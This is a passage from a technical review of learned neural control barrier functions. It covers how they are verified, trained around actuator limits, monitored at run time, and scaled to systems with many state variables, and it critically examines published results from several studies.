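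For a CBF, the checker needs bounds on h, on its slope, and on the system's equations. The slope of a network is a product of terms from each layer, and the Lie derivative multiplies the result by the velocity. A product of two linear functions is not linear, so Vertovec and colleagues use a standard replacement called a *McCormick relaxation*. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

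pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The lower bound on the product pq is linear in p and q. If both lie between 1 and 2, for example, the bound is p + q − 1. At p = q = 1.5, the bound is 2 and the true product is 2.25. The checker approximates the system's equations with a tangent line or plane, plus a guaranteed limit on the error.

Together, these steps turn the CBF condition into a linear inequality on each region. The regions are *simplices*, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so evaluating it at the three corners shows whether the inequality holds. If the bounds prove that the condition holds, the region needs no further checking. If they prove that it fails somewhere, the barrier is invalid. If they prove neither, the checker cuts the simplex across its longest edge and tries again. A graphics card can process many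 simplices at once.

Vertovec and colleagues verified barriers for all six of their systems. Four of the systems have no free input. Of these, the aircraft has three state variables and the others have two. On the easiest of the four, their checker took 1.66 seconds, while dReal took 635 seconds on the same network. On the next, the times were 5.83 and 1,820 seconds. On the third, their checker took 25 seconds and dReal timed out. The networks for these three systems each had two layers of 64 neurons. The network for the fourth system, Darboux, was much larger, with 512 neurons in three layers. Their checker took 145 seconds to verify it, and dReal again timed out.

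Vertovec and colleagues report no dReal times for the remaining two systems, which have a control input. The one with two state variables took 5.86 seconds to check. The cart-pole, with four, took 2,147 seconds and required 3.0 million regions, even though its network was no larger than those that took under half a minute. The checks ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Newer hardware should shorten all these times, but it would not change how fast the number of regions grows.

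Most of the splitting happened where h or the CBF condition was close to zero. Elsewhere, rough bounds were enough. The amount of computation a check needs therefore depends on the margin by which a barrier meets its conditions, as well as on the size of the network and the number of state variables.

Their check also covers more states than the exact ReLU methods do, testing the CBF condition with α(h) = h throughout the safe set instead of only where h = 0. This is more work, but the result is directly useful for a safety filter with the same α, which applies that condition at every state the system visits.

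The alpha-beta-CROWN program does the same kind of calculation but is more general. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues explain how to use it on control problems. The user writes the whole condition, including the controller, the system and the barrier, as one function F and asks whether F is positive everywhere in a box. The program computes a linear lower bound on F and finds the bound's minimum. If the bound is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 and both variables are between 0 and 1, the minimum is 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the box passes because the minimum is positive. The program splits boxes that do not pass, and a graphics card can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

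Such a program usually lets an engineer switch to another property by changing a few lines of code. Vertovec and colleagues argue that boxes are less suitable than simplices for CBFs, because the CBF condition couples several variables and cuts along the axes therefore tighten the bounds less. However, they do not test the two shapes against each other.

### Training a barrier that is easier to check

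A checker is of limited use if the trained barriers keep failing its checks. Counterexample-guided training, used in the studies by Deshmukh and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, adds each violating state to the training data. SEEV does the same, and looks for three kinds of counterexample: unsafe states that the barrier classifies as safe, violations inside a piece, and violations at a join between pieces.

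Retraining on counterexamples concentrates training where sampling missed violations. But each counterexample is a single state, and retraining may correct the barrier there while creating a violation elsewhere. The loop therefore has no general guarantee of ending, and every round requires another full check. A checker with loose bounds may also be unable to provide a violating state.

SEEV therefore also trains networks to have fewer pieces at the zero level. It groups nearby training states for which h is close to zero and penalises differences between their patterns of active neurons. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. For one aircraft network, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the safe set shrank by about 6%. For a spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons,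 verification timed out without the penalty, and the strongest penalty still left 13,930 pieces.

*Certified training* makes the checker's bounds part of the loss. It reduces the worst violation that the bounds allow over a whole region, rather than violations at sampled states as ordinary training does. Training therefore tends to produce networks that satisfy the conditions and also have tight bounds. Li and colleagues point out that the bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN suit this purpose because they are differentiable, so the optimiser can calculate how changing each weight would affect them.

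The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues needs no separate check. It represents regions as *zonotopes*, shapes such as parallelograms and hexagons whose opposite sides are parallel and equal in length. In each training step, the program passes the starting set and the unsafe set through the network to obtain guaranteed ranges for B. It then splits the domain, discards the parts that cannot contain B = 0, and computes a guaranteed range for the Lie derivative on the rest. The loss adds up the worst value in each range. When it reaches zero, the three barrier conditions hold at every state.

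In the one-dimensional example from the first section, with closed loop x′ = −x and B = x² − 1, B is at most −0.75 on the starting states and at least 3 on the unsafe ones, so neither set adds to the loss. If the program has narrowed the zero level down to two intervals, 0.9 to 1.1 and −1.1 to −0.9, the Lie derivative, −2x², is at most −1.62 on both. The total loss is then zero, which proves safety even though the program never found the exact points where B = 0.

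The result is much stronger than zero loss at sampled states. But if the loss does not reach zero, the engineer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the barrier violates a condition or the ranges are too wide. Some excess width is normal because a curved activation function turns a zonotope into a shape that is not a zonotope, which the program has to enclose in a larger zonotope.

### What a failed check means

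A check can fail because the controller is unsafe, the barrier is bad or the bounds are too loose. If the checker returns a state that appears to violate the conditions, the engineer can calculate h and its Lie derivative there with ordinary arithmetic to see whether the violation is real. If it isn't, or if the checker returns no state, the bounds may be too loose, and smaller regions or more computing time may produce a proof.

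A real violation rules out the barrier for that controller, but it does not show that the controller is unsafe. All seven barriers that Ren and colleagues refuted were learned for safe systems that have valid barriers. The starting states lie within 0.2 of the origin, and in every unsafe state all variables are at least 2. In Decay, every variable moves steadily towards zero, so B = |x|² − 1 is a valid barrier, which takes a line or two to check. In Arch3, the distance r from the origin obeys r′ = r(1 − r²), so trajectories from the starting set stay within 1 of the origin. Complex and Linear4d are equally easy to prove safe by hand.

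A barrier can also fail a check because of the controller it is paired with. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used dReal to check a barrier for the aircraft together with a fixed steering formula. At the violating state, h was 0.0033 and would have risen at a rate of 0.0095 with no steering input, but the formula made it fall at a rate of 1.30. The same barrier passed a check that allowed any steering input. In such a case, the engineer can keep both the formula and the barrier by putting a safety filter between the formula and the aircraft.

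Even here, the steering formula may still be safe. Vertovec and colleagues later verified a different barrier for an aircraft that used the same formula without a filter. Proving that a controller is unsafe requires a trajectory from the starting set to an unsafe state. Simulations and reachability tools search for such trajectories, but barrier checkers do not.

### What a successful check covers

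A proof covers only the equations given to the checker, so it does not extend to a real pendulum heavier than the one they describe. It also applies only within the chosen domain. For the cart-pole of Vertovec and colleagues, the formula they check does not rule out the pole tipping past the domain's limit of 30 degrees. The proof therefore guarantees only that, while the state stays in the domain, some allowed force keeps the cart on its permitted stretch.

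The barrier conditions also assume exact arithmetic. A computer that runs the controller or the barrier usually stores numbers to about seven or 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. Checkers that calculate the same way can also make errors, unless they always round their bounds in the safe direction. These errors are usually tiny, but a condition such as w·f(x) ≥ 0 allows a Lie derivative of exactly zero, where any error could change the sign. An engineer can guard against this by requiring a margin, for example a value of at least 0.001 instead of 0. The loss in set-based training already includes a small margin for the unsafe states and the Lie derivative, because both conditions are strict inequalities.

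## Whether a safe input exists within the actuator's limits

A barrier can pass a check and still fail on a real machine if the check allowed inputs that the motor cannot supply. The double integrator, the trolley on a rail described earlier, shows how this happens.

### A mass approaching a wall

Let p be the distance of a mass from a wall at p = 0, and v its velocity, which is negative when the mass approaches the wall. The controller sets the acceleration:

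p′ = v, v′ = u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Full braking means u = 1, so by the earlier stopping-distance formula, an approaching mass can stop in time only if

p ≥ v²/2.

At v = −2 it needs a distance of 2 to stop. From a distance of 1, even with full braking, it hits the wall after about 0.6 units of time, still moving at √(4 − 2) ≈ 1.41. No controller that respects the limit could have prevented the collision, so none can make the set of states with p ≥ 0 invariant.

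Suppose an engineer uses h = p as the barrier anyway, with α(h) = h. The filter's condition becomes v ≥ −p, which does not contain u. A mass at p = 3 with v = −2 satisfies it, so if the main controller proposes no braking, the filter lets the mass coast. Once p drops below 2, no input can satisfy the condition and the filter has no solution. At v = −3, the condition first fails at about p = 3, but the mass needs a distance of 4.5 to stop.

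A barrier that works is h = p − v²/2 for v < 0, and h = p otherwise. While the mass approaches, h changes at the rate v(1 − u), so with α(h) = h the filter requires

u ≥ 1 − h/|v|.

At p = 3 and v = −2, h is 1 and the filter requires at least half braking. At p = 2 and the same v, it requires full braking. Inside the safe set, the required braking never exceeds full braking, so an allowed input always exists.

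This barrier comes from a formula for the stopping distance, which most systems lack. A common substitute is a *high-order CBF*, which restricts how fast the distance may shrink. For the mass, it keeps v + kp at or above zero, where k is a positive constant, by requiring that this quantity shrink no faster than k times its own value:

u ≥ −2kv − k²p.

On the edge of the new set, where v = −kp, the right side equals k|v|, so with a top speed of 2 and a maximum acceleration of 1, k can be at most ½. The mass must then stay at least 4 away from the wall when it moves at 2, which is twice the distance it needs to stop. With k = 1, it could come as close as 2 at that speed, but the filter would then require an acceleration of 2, which is above the maximum.

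For more complicated systems, no formula gives the largest workable k. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a function is a CBF, especially for nonlinear systems with tight input limits.

### Guarantees that assume their conclusion

Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many safety guarantees in robotics are made without checking that a safe input exists within the actuator's limits. Kim reduces them to a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps every trajectory inside a set, then the set is invariant under that controller. If such a controller is simply assumed to exist, even a mass at the wall and moving into it at the speed of light counts as safe.

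The standard CBF theorem also gives no safety guarantee if an author only assumes that h satisfies the condition within the real input limits. Kim therefore insists on separating candidate barriers from valid ones, and describes a typical flawed argument in which an author states a theorem for general systems, uses the distance to an obstacle as the barrier, puts it into a filter and concludes that the robot is safe. The experiments then use a robot model in which the controller sets the velocity directly.

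Such a model, x′ = u, is a *single integrator*, and it stands still when the input is zero. A robot arm also stands still at zero input if its model lets the controller set the joint velocities and leaves the inertia to a lower-level controller. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if it stays in the safe set with no input. Success on a passively safe system is weak evidence that a barrier works, because the system would have stayed safe without it. A robot that stands still is not passively safe if moving obstacles can hit it.

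Kim tested the argument in simulation, with ten round obstacles in a square of 10 by 10 metres and 100 random trials per setting. One controller used a CBF, and the other used a naive constraint that only requires the robot's predicted position to be free of collisions one or two time steps ahead. On a single integrator and a three-joint arm, neither controller had any collisions. On a double integrator with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the naive constraint led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials. The constraint applies only 0.02 seconds ahead. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.02 metres in that time but needs 0.1 metres to stop.

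The high-order CBF did better, depending on k and the speed limit. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision.

| k | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

These results support Kim's main point that the same barrier formula can be safe or unsafe depending on its tuning, but the input limit does not explain all of them. For a single wall, the filter needs an acceleration of at most k times the speed. With k = 4 at 1 m/s, this bound is 4 m/s², within the robot's limit of 5 m/s², but 17 of 100 trials still ended in a collision. With k = 2 at 5 m/s, the bound is 10 m/s², twice the limit, yet no trial ended in a collision. The time step and the presence of several obstacles may contribute, but the experiment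 does not separate their effects.

Kim also counted the trials in which the filter's optimisation problem had no solution, which were at most 8% in any setting. This count probably misses some cases, because it is zero even for the naive constraint, which no input can satisfy when a robot is 0.01 metres from an obstacle and heading straight for it at 1 m/s.

Kim's tuning advice that a steeper α makes the CBF condition harder to satisfy is too general. It is true of the high-order CBF, where a larger k also enlarges the set that the barrier designates as safe. But if h is fixed, a steeper α loosens the inequality inside the set and leaves it unchanged on the boundary, so it cannot remove a solution anywhere in the set.

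Kim does not name or count the papers that make the mistake, so the article does not show how common it is. But some standard benchmarks are open to the same objection. The Duffing oscillator of Zhao and colleagues stays within its limits without any control, and their pendulum has a motor with unlimited strength. Their Dubins car is a better test in this respect because it cannot stop.

### What an unproved barrier is good for

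The best reply to Kim is that a barrier can be useful without a proof. Dawson and colleagues note that an unverified barrier can still guide the training of a controller. They add that an engineer can deploy it with a program that monitors the barrier condition while the machine runs and switches to a fail-safe mode when the condition fails.

Kim's own data give some support to the first reason. Kim used reinforcement learning to train two controllers to steer a robot through a moving crowd, one with a penalty for violating a barrier condition. With 20 moving obstacles and 500 test episodes per controller, the penalty reduced collisions from 19.4% to 15.6%, though this difference could be due to chance. Adding a safety filter at run time had a larger effect, reducing collisions to 10.8% for the ordinary controller and 9.8% for the one trained with the penalty. Kim calls training with the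 penalty "safety-informed" because the controller can still trade safety against reward.

The second reason concerns the timing of the alarm. Suppose a monitor uses the poor barrier h = p for the mass and applies full braking as soon as v ≥ −p fails. At v = −2 the alarm comes at p = 2, which leaves just enough distance to stop. At v = −3 it comes at p = 3, and the mass hits the wall at a speed of about 1.7. A monitor's effectiveness therefore depends on its fail-safe mode and how early it gives warning, and both depend on the actuator's limits. Braking is an obvious fail-safe for a car, but a drone has no equally simple one.

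*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) aims to give earlier warning with a monitor that repeatedly runs a formal check of the neural certificate over the states the system could soon reach. The monitor can trigger the fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. This needs much less computation than checking the whole domain in advance, but the system must have enough time left to react when the check fails.

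Other monitors collect evidence for later repairs. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) distinguishes a safety violation, in which the system has entered an unsafe state, from a certificate violation, in which a barrier condition fails at the current state. Engineers can use the recorded violations to retrain the controller and the barrier. A certificate violation can occur well before any accident, so it is the more useful warning.

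In a system with random disturbances, the condition applies only to the expected change in B, so a single rise does not show that the barrier is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a statistical test that continues while the system runs. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when B rises more than the condition predicts, and shrinks otherwise. If the condition holds, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run, so raising an alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The test does not limit missed alarms, which matter more for safety, and a machine close to its stopping distance may not have time for the monitor to collect enough evidence.

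### Training against the worst saturation

A better solution is to account for the limits during training, so that the filter rarely or never lacks a safe input. Dawson and colleagues describe a simple method in which the filter may violate its inequality by an amount r, at a penalty, and the training loss includes r. The optimiser then changes the barrier to reduce r at the sampled states, but these may not include the rare states where the actuator is too weak.

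In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) instead search for the worst such states. They start from a high-order barrier that ignores the input limits and train a neural network that shrinks the barrier's safe set. At each state on the edge of the set, they compute how fast the barrier's value falls under the best allowed input. If the value falls even under that input, no allowed input keeps the system inside the set, and the actuator *saturates*. For the mass with k = 1, the barrier is v + p, which changes at the rate u + v. At p = 2 and v = −2, it falls at a rate of 1 even under full braking. At p = 1 and v = −1, full braking holds it constant.

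Training alternates between two steps. A search program, the critic, moves 500 states along the edge of the set towards worse saturation. The optimiser then changes the network to reduce saturation at the worst states the critic found. Training did not finish when the critic used only one state per round. The network's form guarantees that the set never includes a state that violates the original constraint and always includes one safe state that the user has chosen. A further loss term rewards larger sets.

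The test system was a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. The sum of the squares of three angles (the drone's roll, the drone's pitch and the pendulum's tilt) must not exceed the square of 45 degrees. Liu and colleagues compared the learned barrier with a hand-designed one, whose two parameters they optimised for the same goal. They also compared it with a form of model predictive control (MPC) whose plans must end in a small set of states already known to be safe.

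| Method | Edge states with a sufficient input | Runs that stayed in the set | Volume compared with the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed barrier | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.87 |
| Safe MPC | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The ranges cover three main controllers: one that outputs zero and two linear ones.

The learned barrier is much more reliable than the hand-designed one, but it is still only a candidate barrier, because at 1% of the sampled edge states no input within the actuator's limits was sufficient. Each run ended just after the system first reached the edge, so the runs did not test repeated encounters. If the filter fails in 0.38% of encounters, and encounters are independent, about 17% of runs with 50 encounters would fail.

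The volumes make the sets look more different than they are, because small differences in width multiply in ten dimensions. The MPC set has 8% of the learned set's volume, which is equivalent to being about 78% as wide in every direction. Liu and colleagues write that the hand-designed barrier does poorly on every measure, but they list its set as 54 times larger than the learned set, or about 1.5 times as wide in every direction. Much of that extra volume may consist of states from which the drone cannot recover, and the comparison does not show how much of it the learned barrier excludes unnecessarily.

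When no allowed input satisfies the inequality, most practical filters still return an input. Liu and colleagues use a *slack variable*, as do Derajić and colleagues on their physical robot, which lets the filter violate the inequality at a penalty. The safety guarantee does not hold while the slack is in use. A study with such a filter should therefore report how often it used the slack, because the solver can succeed even when no allowed input satisfies the inequality.

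### Aiming for the largest safe set

Liu and colleagues begin with a barrier that ignores the limits and shrink its safe set. With VertexCBF, Derajić and colleagues try to learn the largest safe set that the limits allow by approximating the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, V(x). Let c(x) be the margin to the constraint, such as the distance to a wall. Each allowed choice of inputs produces a trajectory from x with a lowest future margin, and V(x) is the highest of these lowest margins. For the mass, c = p and the best choice is full braking, so V = p − v²/2 when v < 0, which is the barrier derived from the stopping distance.

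V satisfies the equation

min { c(x) − V(x), max over allowed u of the rate of change of V } = 0.

This equation means that at every state, either the present margin c is already the lowest, so V = c, or the best input can only hold V constant. Training a network only to reduce its error in this equation may not recover V, because any constant function that lies below c everywhere also satisfies it. If that constant is negative, the resulting barrier classifies no state as safe. Derajić and colleagues therefore also train the network on estimates of V at sampled states.

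To compute these estimates, they only need to check the extreme inputs. When the input enters the equations linearly, the rate of change of V is also linear in the input. A linear function is highest at one end of an interval, or at a corner of a rectangle or any other flat-sided set of allowed inputs. For the mass, these extremes are full acceleration and full braking. Liu and colleagues use the same fact to calculate saturation.

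From each sampled state, a program simulates sequences of corner inputs as a branching tree and looks for the sequence whose smallest margin is largest. A pendulum has two corner inputs, so there are about a million possible sequences of 20 steps. A quadrotor with four inputs has 16 corner inputs and about 10³⁶ possible sequences of 30 steps. The program therefore keeps only the most promising branches, between 150 and 2,000 depending on the system.

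Discarding a good branch can only make the estimate of V too low, which is cautious. Stopping the search too early can make it too high, because the violation may come later. On an underwater vehicle, searching 0.8 seconds ahead, which is less than the braking time, produced a false-safe rate of 3.94%, compared with about 1% when searching 4 seconds ahead. Time steps of 0.4 seconds were too coarse and made the safe set smaller.

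### Results on 15 systems

Derajić and colleagues compared VertexCBF with two alternatives that use the same network design. One trains on the equation alone. The other replaces the tree search with random sampling from the full range of inputs, as in an earlier method, but leaves out that method's other training stages. The comparison therefore tests the estimates, not the complete earlier method. The table shows averages over five training runs for nine of the 15 systems. A dash means the barrier classified no state as safe.

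| System (state variables) | False-safe rate: equation only | Sampled inputs | VertexCBF | Effective safe volume: equation only | Sampled inputs | VertexCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Vertical drone (2) | 36.8% | – | 0% | 35% | 0% | 58% |
| Cart-pole (4) | 88.1% | – | 0.16% | 6% | 0% | 32% |
| Kinematic bicycle (4) | 4.68% | 0.52% | 1.16% | 86% | 91% | 91% |
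| 3D double integrator (6) | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Landing rocket (7) | 76.5% | 56.4% | 1.17% | 9% | 2% | 24% |
| Quadruped trunk (9) | 99.98% | – | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Underwater vehicle (12) | 22.2% | 0.61% | 1.00% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 5.75% | 1.21% | 1.07% | 88% | 91% | 91% |

VertexCBF's large advantages are on the pendulum, the vertical drone, the cart-pole, the rocket and the trunk of a four-legged robot. In all five, gravity pulls the system towards a violation unless the controller acts. The drone must stay within a band 3 metres tall, and its acceleration is 12u − 9.81 m/s², with u between −1 and 1. It needs u ≈ 0.82 to hover, and at full thrust it can slow a fall at only 2.19 m/s², so it needs about 2 metres to stop from a fall at 3 m/s. Most randomly sampled inputs produce weaker thrust, which lets the drone fall.

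The torque limit makes the pendulum much harder to keep safe. The motor can hold it still only within about 10 degrees of upright, but the constraint allows it to tilt up to 17 degrees. Between those angles, the pendulum is safe only if it is already swinging back toward upright fast enough.

On seven of the other systems, including the bicycle and the quadrotor, the task is to avoid a single obstacle in a large space. All three methods have effective volumes of at least 86% on these systems because most states are safe anyway. In the 3D double integrator, for example, the obstacle occupies only 2% of the space of positions. These systems can reveal gross errors but are a poor test of how well a method handles weak actuators.

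VertexCBF does worse than the sampling method on some measures. On the bicycle, its false-safe rate is more than twice as high, and it wrongly classifies more safe states as unsafe (5.0% compared with 3.2%). Its false-safe rate is also higher on the underwater vehicle. On the 3D double integrator and the quadrotor, VertexCBF's false-unsafe rate is above 10%.

A learned set can also leave out a large share of the safe states even when its false-unsafe rate is low. For the quadruped trunk, the rate is 3.1% of the states outside the learned set, which make up 93% of the domain. The wrongly excluded states therefore cover nearly 3% of the domain, while the learned set covers only 7%. This means the learned set contains about 70% of the states from which the simulated robot stayed upright and within its height limits.

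For the seven systems with at most four state variables, Derajić and colleagues also computed the true safe set on a grid. They measured its overlap with the learned set by dividing the volume the two sets share by the volume of their union. VertexCBF scored from 93.4% on the cart-pole to 99.8% on the Dubins car. On the pendulum, the score was 96.4% with VertexCBF but only 33.5% with sampled inputs.

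The equation contributed less to these results than the description of the method suggests. Its weight in the loss was zero for the cart-pole, a robot arm, the quadruped trunk and the underwater vehicle, so on these systems the network learned only from the tree search. The form of the network mattered more, because it computes V as c minus a nonnegative quantity, which keeps the learned set inside the constraint. Without this form, the average false-safe rate rose from 0.16% to 20.4% on the cart-pole and from 0.07% to 15.6% on the quadruped trunk, with large differences between training runs.

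Derajić and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and rely on simulated runs of 3 to 5 seconds. In these runs, the controller always applies the corner input that raises the learned V fastest, which tests whether the machine can stay safe when staying safe is its only task. A safety filter normally lets another controller act until its input would violate the inequality, which can bring the machine to the edge of the set more often and at higher speed. The runs also do not check whether the inequality has a solution at every state.

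## What happens as the number of state variables grows

Derajić and colleagues learned barriers for systems with 12 and 13 state variables, but without a proof. For nonlinear systems with no special structure, most proofs cover at most about five variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of states to cover. Zhao and colleagues trained their car controller on a grid with 256 points per axis. Such a grid has 65,536 points in two dimensions, 16.8 million in three, and about 8 × 10²⁸ in twelve, the dimension of a full quadrotor. Evaluating the twelve-dimensional grid at a billion points per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

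Nobody uses a grid like that in twelve dimensions. The computation needed for a learned barrier depends on sampling states, the size of the network and checking the result, and their contributions grow at very different rates.

### Sampling, network size and checking

Sampling need not become more expensive at all. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, draw N random states and adjust only the last layer of a trained network until it satisfies every certificate condition at all of them. If the last layer has d adjustable constants and

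N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

then with confidence 1 − δ the conditions hold everywhere except on a share ε of the states. The number of state variables does not appear in this formula. With 100,000 samples, the calculation took 9.4 seconds for a system with three variables and 9.5 seconds for one with ten.

The weakness is that a region with a small share of the volume can still be wide in ten dimensions. With a million samples, ε was 0.013% for the ten-variable system. A cube with that share of the volume is 41% as wide as the domain in every direction, compared with 1.1% for a square with the same share of a two-dimensional domain. A fairly large starting set could therefore lie entirely inside the region where the conditions may fail. Kong and colleagues state that their safety probability for this method holds only if the conditions are also met there.

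Engineers can largely choose the size of the network, since only its first layer has to grow with the number of state variables. But a large network is hard to verify even with few state variables. Verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, as Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, so the time taken by every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. A checker that follows the closed loop over time also needs a copy of the controller for each step, which multiplies the number of neurons. The spacecraft controllers that Mandal and colleagues tried mostly took 50 steps or more to dock. A certificate avoids the copies because its conditions concern a single step.

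Dimension matters most for checking. A checker that has to halve a box's width in every direction gets 4 boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Good checkers split only where necessary, but Vertovec and colleagues still needed 36 minutes to check a cart-pole with four variables, using a network no larger than those they checked in under half a minute in lower dimensions.

### Where general methods stop

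Kong and colleagues also have a method that gives a full proof for systems with random disturbances. Such disturbances can push almost any machine into danger eventually, so the proof guarantees a probability of safety instead of absolute safety. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, at most 1 on the starting states, and at least β on the unsafe states. V must also fall on average until the system reaches either its goal or an unsafe state. The system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, so a 95% guarantee requires β = 20. The average rate of change of V depends on its second derivatives as well as its slope, so the network representing V must be smoother than an ordinary barrier, and the bounds are harder to compute.

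As in the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, the loss adds up the worst violations that guaranteed bounds allow over whole regions, so zero loss is a proof. During training, the program splits the regions with the largest violations and merges neighbours that pass comfortably. Kong and colleagues tested how this scales on geometric Brownian motion, a system with linear average motion and noise that depends on the state:

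| State variables | Regions | Equivalent regions per axis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 25 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 19 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 16 | 71 min |
| 5 | 342,208 | 13 | 32 h |

Selective splitting helps, since the equivalent number of regions per axis falls by half, but the total still grows by a factor of more than five with each added variable. An earlier method, which trains first and checks afterwards, ran out of memory at three variables with 434,186 regions.

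These results are for systems whose motion is already fixed. When Kong and colleagues trained a controller together with the certificate, their systems had at most three state variables. Their hardest case, which took 23 hours to train, was moving the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, from near-hover to forward flight.

Proofs exist for six and eight variables, but mainly on systems with simple equations, such as the linear hi-ord benchmark. On other systems the limit can be lower. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour ran two general-purpose methods on Lotka–Volterra population models. With two species, Fossil 2.0 took 47.5 seconds and a method that samples states densely took 85.9 seconds. With three, neither converged within 12 hours. Fossil used 1,000 samples in every dimension, so more tuning might have let it handle more species.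 The paper's own method took 5.2 seconds with two species and 10.1 seconds with a hundred.

### Systems that preserve order

Their method works only for monotone systems, such as some traffic models. In discrete time, with f now giving the next state, monotonicity means that

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where each inequality applies to every component. The unsafe set must also be *upper-closed*, so that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Traffic jams are a natural example, since adding cars to a jammed road doesn't clear it.

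Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier that never decreases as the state variables increase. Consider the set of all states a safe system can reach, together with every state below them. None of these is unsafe, because otherwise a reachable state above it would be unsafe too. The system never leaves this set, because it preserves order. A function that is low on the set and high outside it is therefore such a barrier.

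This makes checking much cheaper. Suppose that the program has divided the states into boxes, and that B ≤ δ marks the safe side. For verification, where the input is a disturbance, it needs to test only corners:

- At the highest corner of a starting box, B must be low enough.
- At the lowest corner of an unsafe box, B must be above δ.
- For any box, if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, it must still be at most δ one step after the highest corner, under the highest input.

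The network B can only be increasing, because it combines nonnegative weights with maxima and minima. If B is above δ at the lowest corner of a box, it is therefore above δ throughout the box, and the box needs no further checks. The training loss adds up violations of exactly these tests, so zero loss is a proof. Two older increasing architectures failed to certify either the traffic or the population model within 12 hours.

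Boxes can be larger if the condition covers more time steps. In the *K-step* version, B has to stay at or below δ only after it has done so for K steps in a row. The table shows the largest system of each kind, with average times on a laptop. Here "verification" means proving safety for a system that has no input or whose input is a disturbance.

| System | State variables | K | Task | Samples | Time |
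|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators on a power-grid network | 13,659 | 2 | find a controller | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | find a controller | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Lotka–Volterra populations | 2,000 | 100 | verification | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | verification, any inflow up to 7.5 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | verification | 16,001 | 3.9 h |

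With n state variables, every sample count equals n + 3K + 1, so it grows linearly with n if K is fixed. But K may have to grow too. When the ribosome model went from 500 sites to 1,000, K doubled from 2,500 to 5,000 and the time nearly quadrupled.

### How hard the large systems are

These problems are easier than their numbers of state variables suggest. In the traffic model, a road segment with density q can send on 15(1 − e^(−0.07q)) cars per unit of time. At a density of about 9.9 this equals 7.5, the largest possible inflow. If every segment has that density, the traffic keeps moving at a constant rate. Since the system preserves order, a road whose densities all start below 9.9 stays below 9.9. In the test they start at 5 or less, and the unsafe threshold is 40. The highest density minus 9.9 is therefore a valid barrier, and the same argument works for any number of segments.

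The oscillators stay safe without a controller. In this version of the Kuramoto model they have no natural frequencies, so without an input each one is only pulled towards its neighbours, and the highest phase can never rise. All phases start at or below π/16, and a state is unsafe only if a phase exceeds π/8. In Kim's terms, the system is passively safe. The power-grid cases use the same equations and take only the pattern of connections from the grid.

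Controller synthesis is easy for this class of problems when safety is the only aim. Lowering the input never raises the state, and a lower state is never less safe, so always applying the lowest allowed input is at least as safe as any other choice. Finding a controller becomes difficult only if it must meet another goal as well, such as letting as many cars as possible onto the motorway. The result with 13,659 oscillators therefore shows that training and checking scale to large systems, but it is weak evidence that the method can find a controller for a hard problem.

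An engineer could also simplify verification by simulating one trajectory from the highest starting corner under the highest input, since every other trajectory stays below it. The certificate adds a proof that covers all future time, whereas a simulation covers only a finite period.

In a small traffic example with two road segments, the one-step test fails with four boxes. From the corner where both densities are 40, the first density rises to 41.7 after one step and peaks at about 46 before the jam clears. With K = 100, the same four boxes were enough, and the calculation took 0.05 seconds. With K = 1, the program needed 103,000 boxes, but cutting the permitted region once on each axis, at a density of 25, would have been enough. From the corner (25, 25) the next state is about (24.78, 24.79), so the maximum of the two densities is a valid one-step barrier. Alavi and colleagues present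 the 103,000 boxes as a sign of how much the longer look-ahead helps, but the number reflects where the program happened to cut, and a better rule for placing the cuts might help as much as a larger K.

### How far the monotone method reaches

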